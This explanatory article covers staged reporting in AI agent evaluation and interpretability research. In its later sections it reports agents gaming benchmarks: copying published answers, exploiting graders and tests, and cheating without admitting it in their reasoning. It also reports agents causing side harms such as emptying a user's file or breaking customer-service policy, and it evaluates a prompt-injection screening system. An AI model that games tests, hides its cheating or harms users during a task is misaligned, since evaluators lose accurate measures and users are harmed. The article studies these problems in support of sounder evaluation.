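# Reporting intermediate results in AI evaluation and interpretability research

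## What staged reporting is and why it is disputed

Staged reporting means giving reviewers the output of every step in an AI evaluation or interpretability study, along with the final result. An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and usually ends in a number such as a pass rate. An interpretability study examines the inside of a model and usually ends in a claim about how the model produces some behaviour. Both involve a series of steps, and each step leaves a record that researchers can publish, archive or delete. People who evaluate AI agents have mostly published only the final number. Some researchers now want the intermediate results published as well, while others doubt that this is worth the effort and the risk.

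### From a task to a score

An evaluation starts with a task, which is an instruction plus some way of telling whether the model has carried it out. "Fix this bug" can be a task if there are software tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. In the simplest case, the evaluator sends the model a prompt and gets text back. In an agent evaluation, a scaffold, meaning the software around the model, gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line and calls it repeatedly in a loop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. At each step, the model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and usually calls a tool, whose result goes into the next step. The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

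A run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript is the record of everything that happened in it. A judge then decides whether the run succeeded. The judge may be a set of software tests, a rule that compares the answer with a stored one, another language model or a person. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which each test instance gets a score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the evaluator reduces these scores to one or a few summary figures, such as percentage accuracy.

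Choices made early in this chain can change the final figure substantially. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested the model OPT on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark. OPT scored 79.1% when each answer option had its own prompt, but 30.2%, close to chance, when all the options appeared together in one prompt after five worked examples. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which kind of prompt produced it.

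### From inputs to a claim about a model's insides

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many components. The researcher chooses inputs that bring out the behaviour being studied and records the activations. She then picks out the components that seem to matter, describes what they do together, and tests the description by interfering with those components.

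Activation patching, a common method, illustrates how much happens between those steps. A researcher runs the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" and stores the activations. She then runs the Italy prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the France prompt. She measures how strongly the output favours Paris over Rome before and after the replacement, and the difference is the component's score. She repeats this for every component, and the high-scoring ones become the candidate circuit, the subset of components that supposedly carries out the behaviour. She still has to check that each one is necessary, for instance by removing it and seeing whether the circuit does worse.

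Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that an unnatural second prompt can produce spurious scores, and that switching from raw output values to probabilities can reverse the ranking of the components. A published diagram of the circuit does not show how the circuit would have looked under the other choice.

### Terms

The ordered steps of an evaluation or interpretability study form a pipeline, and each step with a defined input and output is a stage. An *end-point score* is the final number or verdict, reported without the outputs of earlier stages. The term also covers an interpretability claim reported this way, such as "these twelve components carry out the task". An *intermediate output* is what a stage produces before the final result, such as a transcript, a judge's verdict, or a table of component scores. *Staged reporting* means giving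 reviewers the intermediate output of each stage along with the final result. A reviewer is anyone who must judge a result they did not produce, including regulators, outside evaluators and journal referees, so staged reporting need not be public.

The outputs also have to come in *scrutable form*, meaning that a competent outsider can read them, trace them to their source and check them. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of tracing with the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The paper's reporting system gives the same score with a path that lists the MATH family of benchmarks, a collection from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the version named MATH-500, its advanced-math portion, and accuracy as the measure. A reader needs this path to look up the score.

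### An invented example

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same ten programming puzzles. Both have a web browser for reading documentation, and each passes six puzzles. Model A writes all its own solutions. Model B writes its own solutions to three of those six, but for each of the other three it searches for the puzzle's title, finds a page with the answer and copies it. Software tests grade the solutions, and the copied code passes them.

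| What the evaluator reports | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| End-point score | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Item-level record (result for each puzzle) | passes puzzles 1 to 6 | passes puzzles 1 to 6 |
| Transcripts | own solutions to puzzles 1 to 6 | own solutions to puzzles 1 to 3, copied solutions to 4 to 6 |

The difference appears only in the transcripts. Even the result for each puzzle is the same for both models.

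It is less clear how the evaluator should handle the copied answers. Counting them as failures gives Model B 3 of 10, but Model B might have solved some of those puzzles unaided, and only a new run without the browser would settle that. Dropping puzzles 4 to 6 for both models makes them equal again, at 3 of 7, but discards three honest successes by Model A. A reviewer also needs the instructions as well as the transcript, because Model B did nothing wrong if the instructions allowed any use of the web. This example is invented, but Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges on blogs or browsed to the dataset that held the benchmark.

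### Why code and raw files fall short

Staged reporting differs from releasing code, which many researchers already do. Code lets a reviewer repeat the pipeline, but this produces new runs, and the published score is based on the original ones. Repeating the work may also take a lot of money and computing time. The evaluation by Liang and colleagues comprised 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one whole scenario. It required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

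Code often goes unchecked because reviewers lack the time or resources to run it, as Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an automated checker and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten from human-written repositories and twenty by AI research agents. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, though this is a strict count and many of the failures were minor, such as missing packages. In a more serious case, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the replication gave 0.72. The agent had computed the figure on only a subset of the examples. A list of the examples used, which is an intermediate output, would have let a reader spot this without running anything. Human experts who did the same checks by hand took an average of 2.2 hours per piece.

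Raw files have the opposite problem, because they contain all the detail in a form that is hard to use. A single agent run can involve thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If an evaluator uploads a folder of such transcripts without the task names, the judge's verdicts or the agent's instructions, a reviewer who opens a file at random cannot tell whether that run counted towards the score. To make the folder scrutable, the evaluator has to link each transcript to its task and verdict, and show how each verdict enters the average.

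### The two positions

Supporters of staged reporting hold that a score cannot be checked without the steps that produced it. A 60% pass rate could reflect real ability, copied answers, a judge that accepts wrong solutions, or a faulty test environment that failed a model capable of 80%. Better benchmarks would help, but their designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. The same problem arises in interpretability, where Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. It took a third study to establish that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Supporters add that much of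 the material already exists. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run generates a response and a score for each item, and evaluators routinely discard these once they have the average, so keeping and releasing them requires no new runs.

Supporters of publishing only end-point scores argue that scores let people compare systems, but only if every system faces the same tasks under the same rule. This was hard to achieve even with plain scores. Before the work of Liang and colleagues, models had on average been tested on just 17.9% of the core scenarios in their benchmark. Transcripts are long and differ between agents. To read them in bulk, evaluators need language models as judges and must check those judges too, which takes money that could pay for more tasks or runs. Publication can also do harm, because test questions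 that reach the open web may end up in later models' training data and spoil the test, and records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards show future attackers what to do. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's federal industry department, tells evaluators to withhold both kinds of material from the public, though it otherwise favours openness. Finally, a metric fixed in advance is hard to present misleadingly, while an author with ten thousand transcripts can always find a few in which the favoured model looks brilliant or its failures look like near misses. Supporters also argue that a customer who wants bugs fixed cares whether the agent fixes them, and that an unforeseen shortcut that works is a sign of ability.

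The positions are closer than they sound, because staged reporting still includes the end-point score. Both Kirgis and colleagues and ISED address the worry about leaks by giving only approved reviewers access to the records. The worry about spin is a good reason to commit to a headline measure before the data come in, but a weaker reason to withhold the transcripts afterwards, since critics need them to show that an author has picked the flattering ones.

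The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Kirgis and colleagues assert that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, but they do not measure the trade-off directly. One of their cases does support the claim. They examined a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. More runs on those tasks would have made the score more precise without making it correct. An evaluator with sound tasks and too few runs might reasonably spend the money on more runs instead.

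### Origins and present practice

Researchers in other fields have long called for records more detailed than an average. Educational testers have long analyzed each test question separately, and in 2001 biologists drew up a standard for the minimum information to include in reports on microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. In AI, the early calls for such records concerned ordinary benchmarks. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues published the HELM benchmark with results for 30 models on 42 scenarios, and released all the raw prompts and completions behind them.

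Burnell and colleagues made the general argument in *Science* in April 2023, asking researchers to release every recorded result for each system on each test instance, including traces of what the system did where these existed. They pointed to HELM as proof that this was possible. One of their examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of its results showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Outsiders could rarely produce such a breakdown, and Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis from 2018 in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They wrote that few researchers released all their results because cleaning and documenting them earned little credit, and because many feared that others would find flaws in their systems or beat them to a follow-up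 paper.

Since then the practice has spread unevenly. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a common format. Several prominent leaderboards for coding and command-line agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside their scores. Interpretability research has no comparable practice. In 2026, Lan and colleagues were still arguing for a shared place to post replications, negative results and criticism.

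Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the results, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the outside reports gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports gave 0.0%. The count relies on community repositories, so it may treat settings that a developer disclosed elsewhere as missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any result.

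## Setting out the stages and accounting for every run

An evaluator who plans to report every stage has to define the stages before the first run. If she waits until afterwards, some outputs will already be gone, and she will be choosing her counting rules knowing how each one affects the score. Prespecification means choosing the analysis and the main result to report before seeing the data. A preregistration is a dated copy of that plan, stored where the author cannot change it unnoticed. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their reporting framework but leave the plan itself to separate registries.

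### What to fix before the runs

Suppose an evaluator plans to run an agent five times on each of 100 tasks, for 500 runs in total. She first lists the stages of a run and the output she will keep from each. For the launch, this is a ledger with one line for every planned run, even if the run produces nothing. For the agent's work it is the transcript, for answer extraction the final answer or an error message, for grading the verdict, and for averaging the grades the table of results. A run that crashes in its first second may leave no transcript, so without the ledger it would be missing from the study.

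She then states which runs she may exclude from the count and how often she may restart a crashed run. A loose restart rule can raise the score by itself, because restarting whenever something "went wrong" gives the agent more attempts than the plan allowed.

She also has to define the main result precisely enough that two people would compute the same number. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, lists four details to report for each outcome: the variable measured, the metric used in the analysis, how the values are combined, and the time point. For the agent, these could be whether the software tests pass, whether the first attempt counts or the best of five, whether scores are averaged over tasks or attempts, and how many steps the agent gets.

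The number of runs belongs in the plan too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the guideline, explains that testing accumulating data repeatedly, each time at the usual 5% threshold, raises the overall chance of a false positive well above 5%. An evaluator who watches the running score and stops when it looks good has the same problem.

Last, she needs a rule that classifies every outcome as a pass or a fail, including when an agent refuses the task, runs out of steps, breaks the task's rules or submits something the grading program cannot read. Nobody can foresee every case, so the rule also needs a default, such as counting any unlisted outcome as a failure and reporting how many such outcomes occurred.

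### The flow table

A flow table counts the runs that enter each stage and the runs that drop out there, with the reasons. The CONSORT flow diagram, a well-developed version from medicine, follows the patients in a trial from recruitment to analysis. EQUATOR Network's *22a. Participant Numbers*, part of an online guide to CONSORT, lists the counts authors should give: how many people were assessed, were randomly assigned, received the intended treatment, completed follow-up and entered the main analysis. Authors give the counts for the stages after random assignment separately for each treatment group, because the patients who drop out are unlikely to resemble the rest and some miss their follow-up because the treatment harmed them.

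Authors also have to distinguish patients who stopped attending from patients the investigators removed. For removed patients, EQUATOR Network's *22b. Losses and exclusions* requires the exact reason and does not accept "protocol deviation" as sufficient. The equivalent phrase in an AI evaluation would be "invalid run".

The distinction carries over fairly well. A server failure resembles a patient moving away, whereas leaving out unreadable answers is the investigator's decision. Crashes may not be random either. Long runs have more time to crash, so if hard tasks produce longer runs, excluding crashed runs leaves an easier set of tasks.

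Particle physicists use a table, often called a cutflow, for a similar purpose. A collider produces far more collisions than anyone can study, so analysts apply a series of requirements, such as a minimum energy for certain particles, and list how many events remain after each one. They often give these counts for simulated events, so another group can apply the same requirements to its own simulation and find the row where its counts begin to differ. If an AI evaluator lists her stages in a fixed order, someone who repeats her work and gets a different score can likewise see where the difference arose.

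Here is a flow table for the 500 runs, with invented results.

| Stage | Runs entering | Runs dropping out | Reason | Runs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works on the task | 500 | 20 | crash | 480 |
| Program extracts the answer | 480 | 30 | unreadable answer | 450 |
| Judge grades the answer | 450 | 0 | none | 450 (270 passes, 180 failures) |

The evaluator can now report three different pass rates:

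- 270 of 450 graded runs, or 60%
- 270 of 480 finished runs, or 56%
- 270 of 500 planned runs, or 54%

All three rates are calculated correctly. The first leaves out every run without a grade. The second counts an unreadable answer as the agent's failure but leaves out crashes, which seems reasonable if the evaluator's own servers caused them. The third counts every run that did not end in a pass as a failure, and might suit a customer who cares only whether the work gets done. A reader who sees only "60%" cannot tell which calculation produced it. With the table, she can work out all three rates and how much the missing runs could have changed the result. If all 50 had passed, the rate would have been 320 of 500, or 64%, so the rate for the full set lies between 54% and 64%.

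The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model has no crashes and only five unreadable answers, and passes 285 of its 495 graded runs. It ranks behind the first model as a share of graded runs (58% to 60%) but ahead as a share of planned runs (57% to 54%). The table therefore needs separate counts for each model, as a trial report needs them for each treatment group.

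Some evidence suggests that these conventions improve reporting. The EQUATOR guide cites a review of trials in general medical journals, in which articles with a flow diagram described what happened to participants much more thoroughly than those without one. Hopewell and colleagues cite a larger review, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. Neither comparison establishes cause, because careful authors may be more likely to draw the diagram or publish in those journals.

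### Readable outputs and sound evidence

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, kept this kind of account for a pipeline in which the language model GLM-5.2 assessed consumer complaints. Rahman prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 60 cases: clean, compressed with loss of detail, incomplete, and conflicting. Each version went through three stages, in which the model made a decision, audited it, and then tried to recover from any problem (escalation). The plan was therefore for 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 calls to the model.

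The ledger has 720 lines and the dataset has 713 rows. Connection errors and timeouts account for the other seven, three with clean evidence and four with conflicting evidence. Rahman left these seven out of the rates for each stage, so the denominators vary between 58 and 60. A separate analysis follows each case through all three stages, giving 240 sequences. The missing calls leave six sequences incomplete, and Rahman counts those six as failures, for a total of 223 failures in 240, or 92.9%. Without them the rate would be 217 of 234, or 92.7%. The difference is trivial in this study, but the published counts let readers see that the missing calls are excluded from one analysis and treated as failures in the other.

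The main finding is that when evidence was damaged, a larger share of outputs was parser-valid but no stage succeeded. An output is parser-valid if it has the format and fields a program needs to read it. A stage succeeds, by Rahman's definition, if its output is parser-valid and also contains a positive judgement of validity. With clean evidence, 30 of 59 decisions were parser-valid, and all 30 succeeded. With compressed evidence, 51 of 60 were parser-valid, and none succeeded. The pattern held for all three kinds of damaged evidence at all three stages, though for evidence with missing parts, the rise in parser-valid outputs was small enough to be chance. A developer who monitored only parser validity would have concluded that losing evidence improved the system.

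The zeros need careful interpretation, though, because validity was judged from the model's own output and no person checked it. Under this rule, a model that correctly reports that its evidence is inadequate may count as a failure. That could explain part of the result, since the audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 of its readable outputs on damaged evidence. Rahman did not measure how well the model deferred in such cases. The clean condition was also a weak baseline, because only about half its outputs were readable. Still, the study shows that readability and stage success can move in opposite directions, so an evaluator should report them separately.

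Rahman released the code, counts, result tables and cleaned summaries of each call, but withheld the raw prompts, raw responses, complaint records and run archives. Reviewers can recompute the published rates, but they cannot read the responses to check whether the model judged its evidence correctly. They also cannot replay the calls exactly, even though the whole experiment cost an estimated $2.27 at most.

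### Comparing stages record by record

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their own system for screening text for malicious instructions before an AI application reads it. A rule module and a semantic stage, which compares the text with known examples, feed a policy stage that allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. In one configuration, a language model also reviews some of the referrals. The authors ran CASCADE with and without this review on the same 5,000 texts.

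| Final status | Without model review | With model review |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a person | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Blocked | 51 | 1,543 |

Calculating an error rate meant reducing three outcomes to two. If a referral counts as an alarm, the configuration without model review raises false alarms on 11.70% of the harmless texts and catches 94.77% of the malicious ones. If only a block counts, the rates for the same run are 1.51% and 0.80%. Readers can't tell from either pair of figures that the system sends 68.5% of all texts to a person. The two configurations also have identical scores when referrals count as alarms, although model review moved 1,492 texts from referral to blocking. Printing the three outcome counts beside the error rates would show all of this, and any developer of such a system already has those counts.

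The audit also found mistakes in the authors' earlier account of CASCADE, which had compared a rule engine running alone with the full pipeline as if the pipeline were that engine plus further stages. A text-by-text comparison of the rule outputs showed that the engine had flagged 2,216 texts and the pipeline's rule module 3,707, so the two were different programs. The pipeline caught 1,173 more malicious texts than the engine, but that gain can't be attributed to the later stages because the rule module had also changed. The pipeline's internal records suggest that its later stages mostly filtered out false alarms. The rule module alone would have flagged 52.66% of the harmless texts, and the later stages reduced this to 11.70%.

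Other errors were found in the same way. The documented rule for blocking a text took effect only among the first 48 texts, because a calibration component used different thresholds while it warmed up. Repeated texts in the test set confirmed this. The system blocked twelve malicious texts early on but only referred them when they appeared again. Another component, designed to inspect an application's replies, had instead been reading the first 100 characters of each input. In the configuration without model review, it caused all 23 blocks of harmless texts, one of which was a question about resetting a forgotten password. The previous version of the paper had stated that this component flagged nothing.

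Even these records had gaps. The policy stage's decision depends on a combined score, but the log kept only the semantic stage's score and omitted the thresholds in force for each text. The released code contained four candidate values for the referral threshold. The authors worked out that 0.36 was the one in use because scores clustered at fixed distances below it, but they could not recover the blocking threshold. When listing the outputs to keep, evaluators should therefore include the input to each stage and the exact quantity used to make its decision.

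The accounting can start with the test items, before any runs. About two-thirds of the 5,000 texts consisted of a fixed template wrapped around another text, nearly always one already in the set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put the number of independent items at 1,286 at most. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a template, and with referrals counted as alarms, CASCADE caught 85.84% of the malicious texts and raised false alarms on 21.13% of the harmless ones, clearly worse than its results on the full set. This evidence comes from one system and one test set, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

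### Exploratory work

A researcher might object that she cannot plan stages before she knows where the work will lead. Someone searching for a circuit finds out which components matter by looking, and someone reading agent transcripts for the first time will see behaviour she did not plan for. If she has to follow a plan, she may ignore what she finds or write a plan too vague to rule anything out. The CASCADE audit gives the objection some support, since the repeated texts that exposed the warm-up problem were in the test set by accident.

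Prespecification limits what an author may describe as planned, but she can still look at anything. The checklist by Hopewell and colleagues requires authors to report and explain important changes made after a trial has begun, including unplanned outcomes and analyses. It also requires them to separate prespecified analyses from post hoc ones, which are chosen after seeing the data. Rahman, for example, ran a 750-row simulation, a pilot and some smaller studies before the main experiment, and these helped to define the kinds of damaged evidence. Rahman labelled these exploratory and did not pool their results with the 720 calls. The ledger and the flow table are also compatible with exploration, because a researcher can count her runs without knowing what they will show.

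A reader cannot verify that an analysis labeled as planned was planned unless a dated plan exists. Exploration can also affect a result that looks confirmatory if the researcher tunes her method on the data she later reports. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge that CASCADE's thresholds were chosen without any data outside the test set, and they present every figure as a measurement on development data. A researcher can avoid this problem by setting some tasks or prompts aside, exploring the rest freely, and then writing a plan and running it once on the part she set aside. With only 50 tasks, she may not have enough to set any aside. She can then still publish the result as exploratory, and readers should treat it as a hypothesis to test on new tasks.

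## Recording what the model did in each run

The ledger and the flow table show that a run took place and how it ended. To find out what happened in between, a reviewer needs the log, which contains the transcript, settings and grading. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. A reviewer needs different parts for different questions.

### The parts of a log

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its rules, the tools and stopping conditions set by the scaffold, and any system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The benchmark, the scaffold and the company serving the model may each supply some of these inputs, so they can be hard to reconstruct.

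For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and published the logs. One benchmark was the airline part of τ-Bench, in which the agent plays a customer-service worker. The scaffold they used for it, from the benchmark's official repository, puts worked examples into the prompt. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they found through an automated search of the logs that some of the examples were tasks from the test itself, and they discarded every result from that scaffold.

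The inputs should also identify the exact model. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day it came out and kept the old name. Runs from before and after the switch look as if they tested the same model.

The execution record should cover every step of the agent's loop, including error messages. Without them, a run in which the agent hit a provider's request limit can look like a wrong answer. The model's written reasoning is useful because it may reveal an intention before the model acts on it, but a reviewer can't rely on it. In tests that CyberScoop reported on in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models often cheated on hacking tasks without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

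The outputs are the agent's final submission and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's input, the rule it applied and its decision, because the judge can also make mistakes.

| Question about a run | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Did the agent do capable work that the score missed? | execution |
| Did it take a forbidden shortcut? | all instructions and rules, execution |
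| Did the shortcut earn a pass? | the same, plus the verdict |
| Did the judge grade the run correctly? | instructions, execution, submission, answer key, grading rule, verdict |
| Did the agent tell the customer the truth? | company policy, tool results, messages to the customer |

It is easy to design a log that doesn't show whether what the agent said was accurate. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that a list of tool calls can show that an agent used the right tools in the right order without showing whether it quoted the right price or described a policy accurately.

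### What a score can hide

People rely on benchmark scores when they decide whether to release or use an agent. Kirgis and colleagues identify three inferences behind such decisions: from the score to the agent's capability, from capability to usefulness in real work, and from capability to safe use. They argue that a score alone does not support any of these inferences.

A score can overstate capability if the agent passes without doing what the evaluator meant to test. Hamin and Edelman give examples in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST. CVE-Bench asks an agent to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, but the grading program checks only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would trap the server in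 an endless loop. Instead, it took the server down by flooding it with random data, and the run passed. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the evaluator intends to measure and what the task checks, even if the model broke no stated rule. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents passed by cheating in 4.80% of the logs.

The figures for other benchmarks were much lower. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found published solutions online and passed that way in 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, 0.1% of the logs showed agents passing by looking up later versions of the code, and 0.2% showed them passing by exploiting the tests. CAISI's staff confirmed each of these cases by hand, but its search tool may have missed others, so the figures are lower bounds. The rates also varied by model. According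 to CAISI, all five passes that exploited the SWE-bench tests came from o4-mini, which made 498 attempts, so its rate was about 1%.

Cheating at these rates would barely change a SWE-bench score. It could matter more on CVE-Bench, where the data covered only 15 tasks and several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. CAISI's *Background* to the report mentions a larger effect at Scale AI, another evaluator, which caught models looking up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%, though some of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate information.

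CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. For example, agents frequently tried to guess the secret strings that solve Cybench puzzles, but never succeeded. All five models in AISI's more recent tests attempted to cheat: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. An attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds, so an evaluator should report attempts separately from the passes gained by cheating.

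Scores can also be too low. AssistantBench, a test of web research, required agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold used by Kapoor and colleagues required them to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. When Claude Opus 4 could not confirm which house was the smallest sold in a Canadian province between certain dates, it marked the attempt as unsuccessful and explained what was missing. The grading program then graded the explanation as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues report that conflicts like this lowered the models' measured accuracy and precision. Kirgis and colleagues cite a larger error on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which caused Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy to be underestimated by 17%.

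It is harder to say how often such problems cause failures. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On CORE-Bench, these obstacles appeared in 40.3% of failed runs and 10.6% of successful ones. On AssistantBench, the figures were 56.4% and 2.3%, but the search rule there flagged only runs without a final answer, so very few successful runs could have qualified. Figures for failed runs can mislead without those for successful runs. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 97.7% of failed runs contained a tool error, but so did every successful run. Even on CORE-Bench, an agent might still have failed through a later mistake if the obstacle had been removed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that to find out, they would have had to restore each run at the point of failure,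 correct the error and let the agent continue.

Even when the grading is correct, a good benchmark score may not mean that a model can do real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. Many of the objections concerned readability or the project's coding standards. A reviewer could find these problems by reading the submitted code, without the rest of the log.

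The execution record can also show useful work behind a low score. On SciCode, agents solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues found that some wrote their own tests. Agents solved at least one part of the task 50.2% of the time when they wrote a test and passed it, compared with 26.9% otherwise. This doesn't establish that writing tests helped, since easier tasks may make both passing a test and solving a part more likely.

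Finally, an agent can do what the user asked and cause harm along the way. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice must not add the same content again. The agent met this condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. The ordinary test checked only the merged file, so the run passed. On average, leading agents completed 95.1% of the benchmark's 150 tasks. They completed 58.2% of all tasks while causing the harm in question, and only 37.0% without causing it.

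Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker agents had already succeeded and caused harm, so those rates do not apply to ordinary programming. The result does show that the problem persists in stronger models.

Cao and colleagues examined three models on τ-Bench, a customer-service test, and found that 27–78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking the airline's policy or giving the customer wrong information. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-Bench, a later version of the test. The rules included asking the customer for confirmation and checking the result after a change. These are counts of broken rules, and an evaluator should keep them separate from counts of harm, because skipping a confirmation may do no damage in a particular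 run.

### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues found that 25 of 50 customer-service tasks in τ-Bench Airline were faulty. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document, look things up in a database and change bookings. Their study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The main measure was pass^k, which estimates how often an agent would succeed on the same task k times in a row. A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly four times out of five may be too unreliable to use, and an average pass rate does not penalise this much. The formula is

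pass^k = (1/T) × Σ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k) ]

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, and cᵢ is the number of those runs that passed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum is over all tasks. For each task, the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 runs on a task and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 56 of them contain only passes, so the task contributes 56/252, or 22%. Raising the 80% pass rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but that shortcut overestimates the true value on average.

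In results from Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 60% of its runs on the airline tasks, and its pass^4 was 44%. If it had a 60% chance of passing every task, its pass^4 would have been about 13%. The higher actual figure means that GPT-5 passed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for signs that the more capable agents were failing relatively more often. From these they wrote a rubric for recognising faulty tasks. Two language models applied the rubric to the logs of failed runs, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks they found, nine had expected actions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 across the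 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The agents averaged 1.6% on the 25 removed tasks, since the overall average of 20.8% is midway between that and the 40.0% average on the 25 remaining tasks. Removing a different 25 tasks could have raised the average to at most 41.6%, and only if the agents had scored zero on all of them.

Both faulty tasks and difficult ones would produce this pattern. Removing the hardest half of a sound benchmark would also raise the score a lot, without revealing any hidden capability. Because the search began with tasks that agents almost never solved, the evidence that the tasks were faulty has to come from the manual checks, not from the size of the rise.

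Many of the faults are specific enough for an outsider to confirm without knowing any scores. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes the price but not the cabin. In another, the grading program rejects correct actions because the data types don't match. Several answer keys require a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent fails if it follows its instructions. A low score on these tasks is weak evidence of an agent's ability. The ambiguous tasks are more debatable, because a better agent might have worked out what the customer meant.

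Readers can use the published averages to test roughly how much the debatable cases matter. The removed tasks contributed so little to the total that the result depends mainly on the number removed.

| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Average pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20.8% |
| The 17 with policy, database, tool or grading faults | 33 | 30.3–31.5% |
| The 20 that a separate team also flagged | 30 | 33.3–34.7% |
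| All 25 | 25 | 40.0% |

The ranges in the middle rows are calculated from the two published averages. The separate team, at Amazon AGI, had checked the same benchmark by hand, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of its work only after finishing their own. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. Two random selections of that size would share about 12. The agreement supports the manual checks, though both teams may have been more inclined to find fault with tasks that agents failed. GPT-5 alone had flagged 35 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues rejected about a third of them after checking by hand.

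Even on the stricter counts, faulty tasks lowered the average by about ten points or more. Kirgis and colleagues go further and conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' capability by nearly half. That would follow if the agents did as well on repaired versions of the 25 tasks as on the others, but nobody has tested this directly by repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

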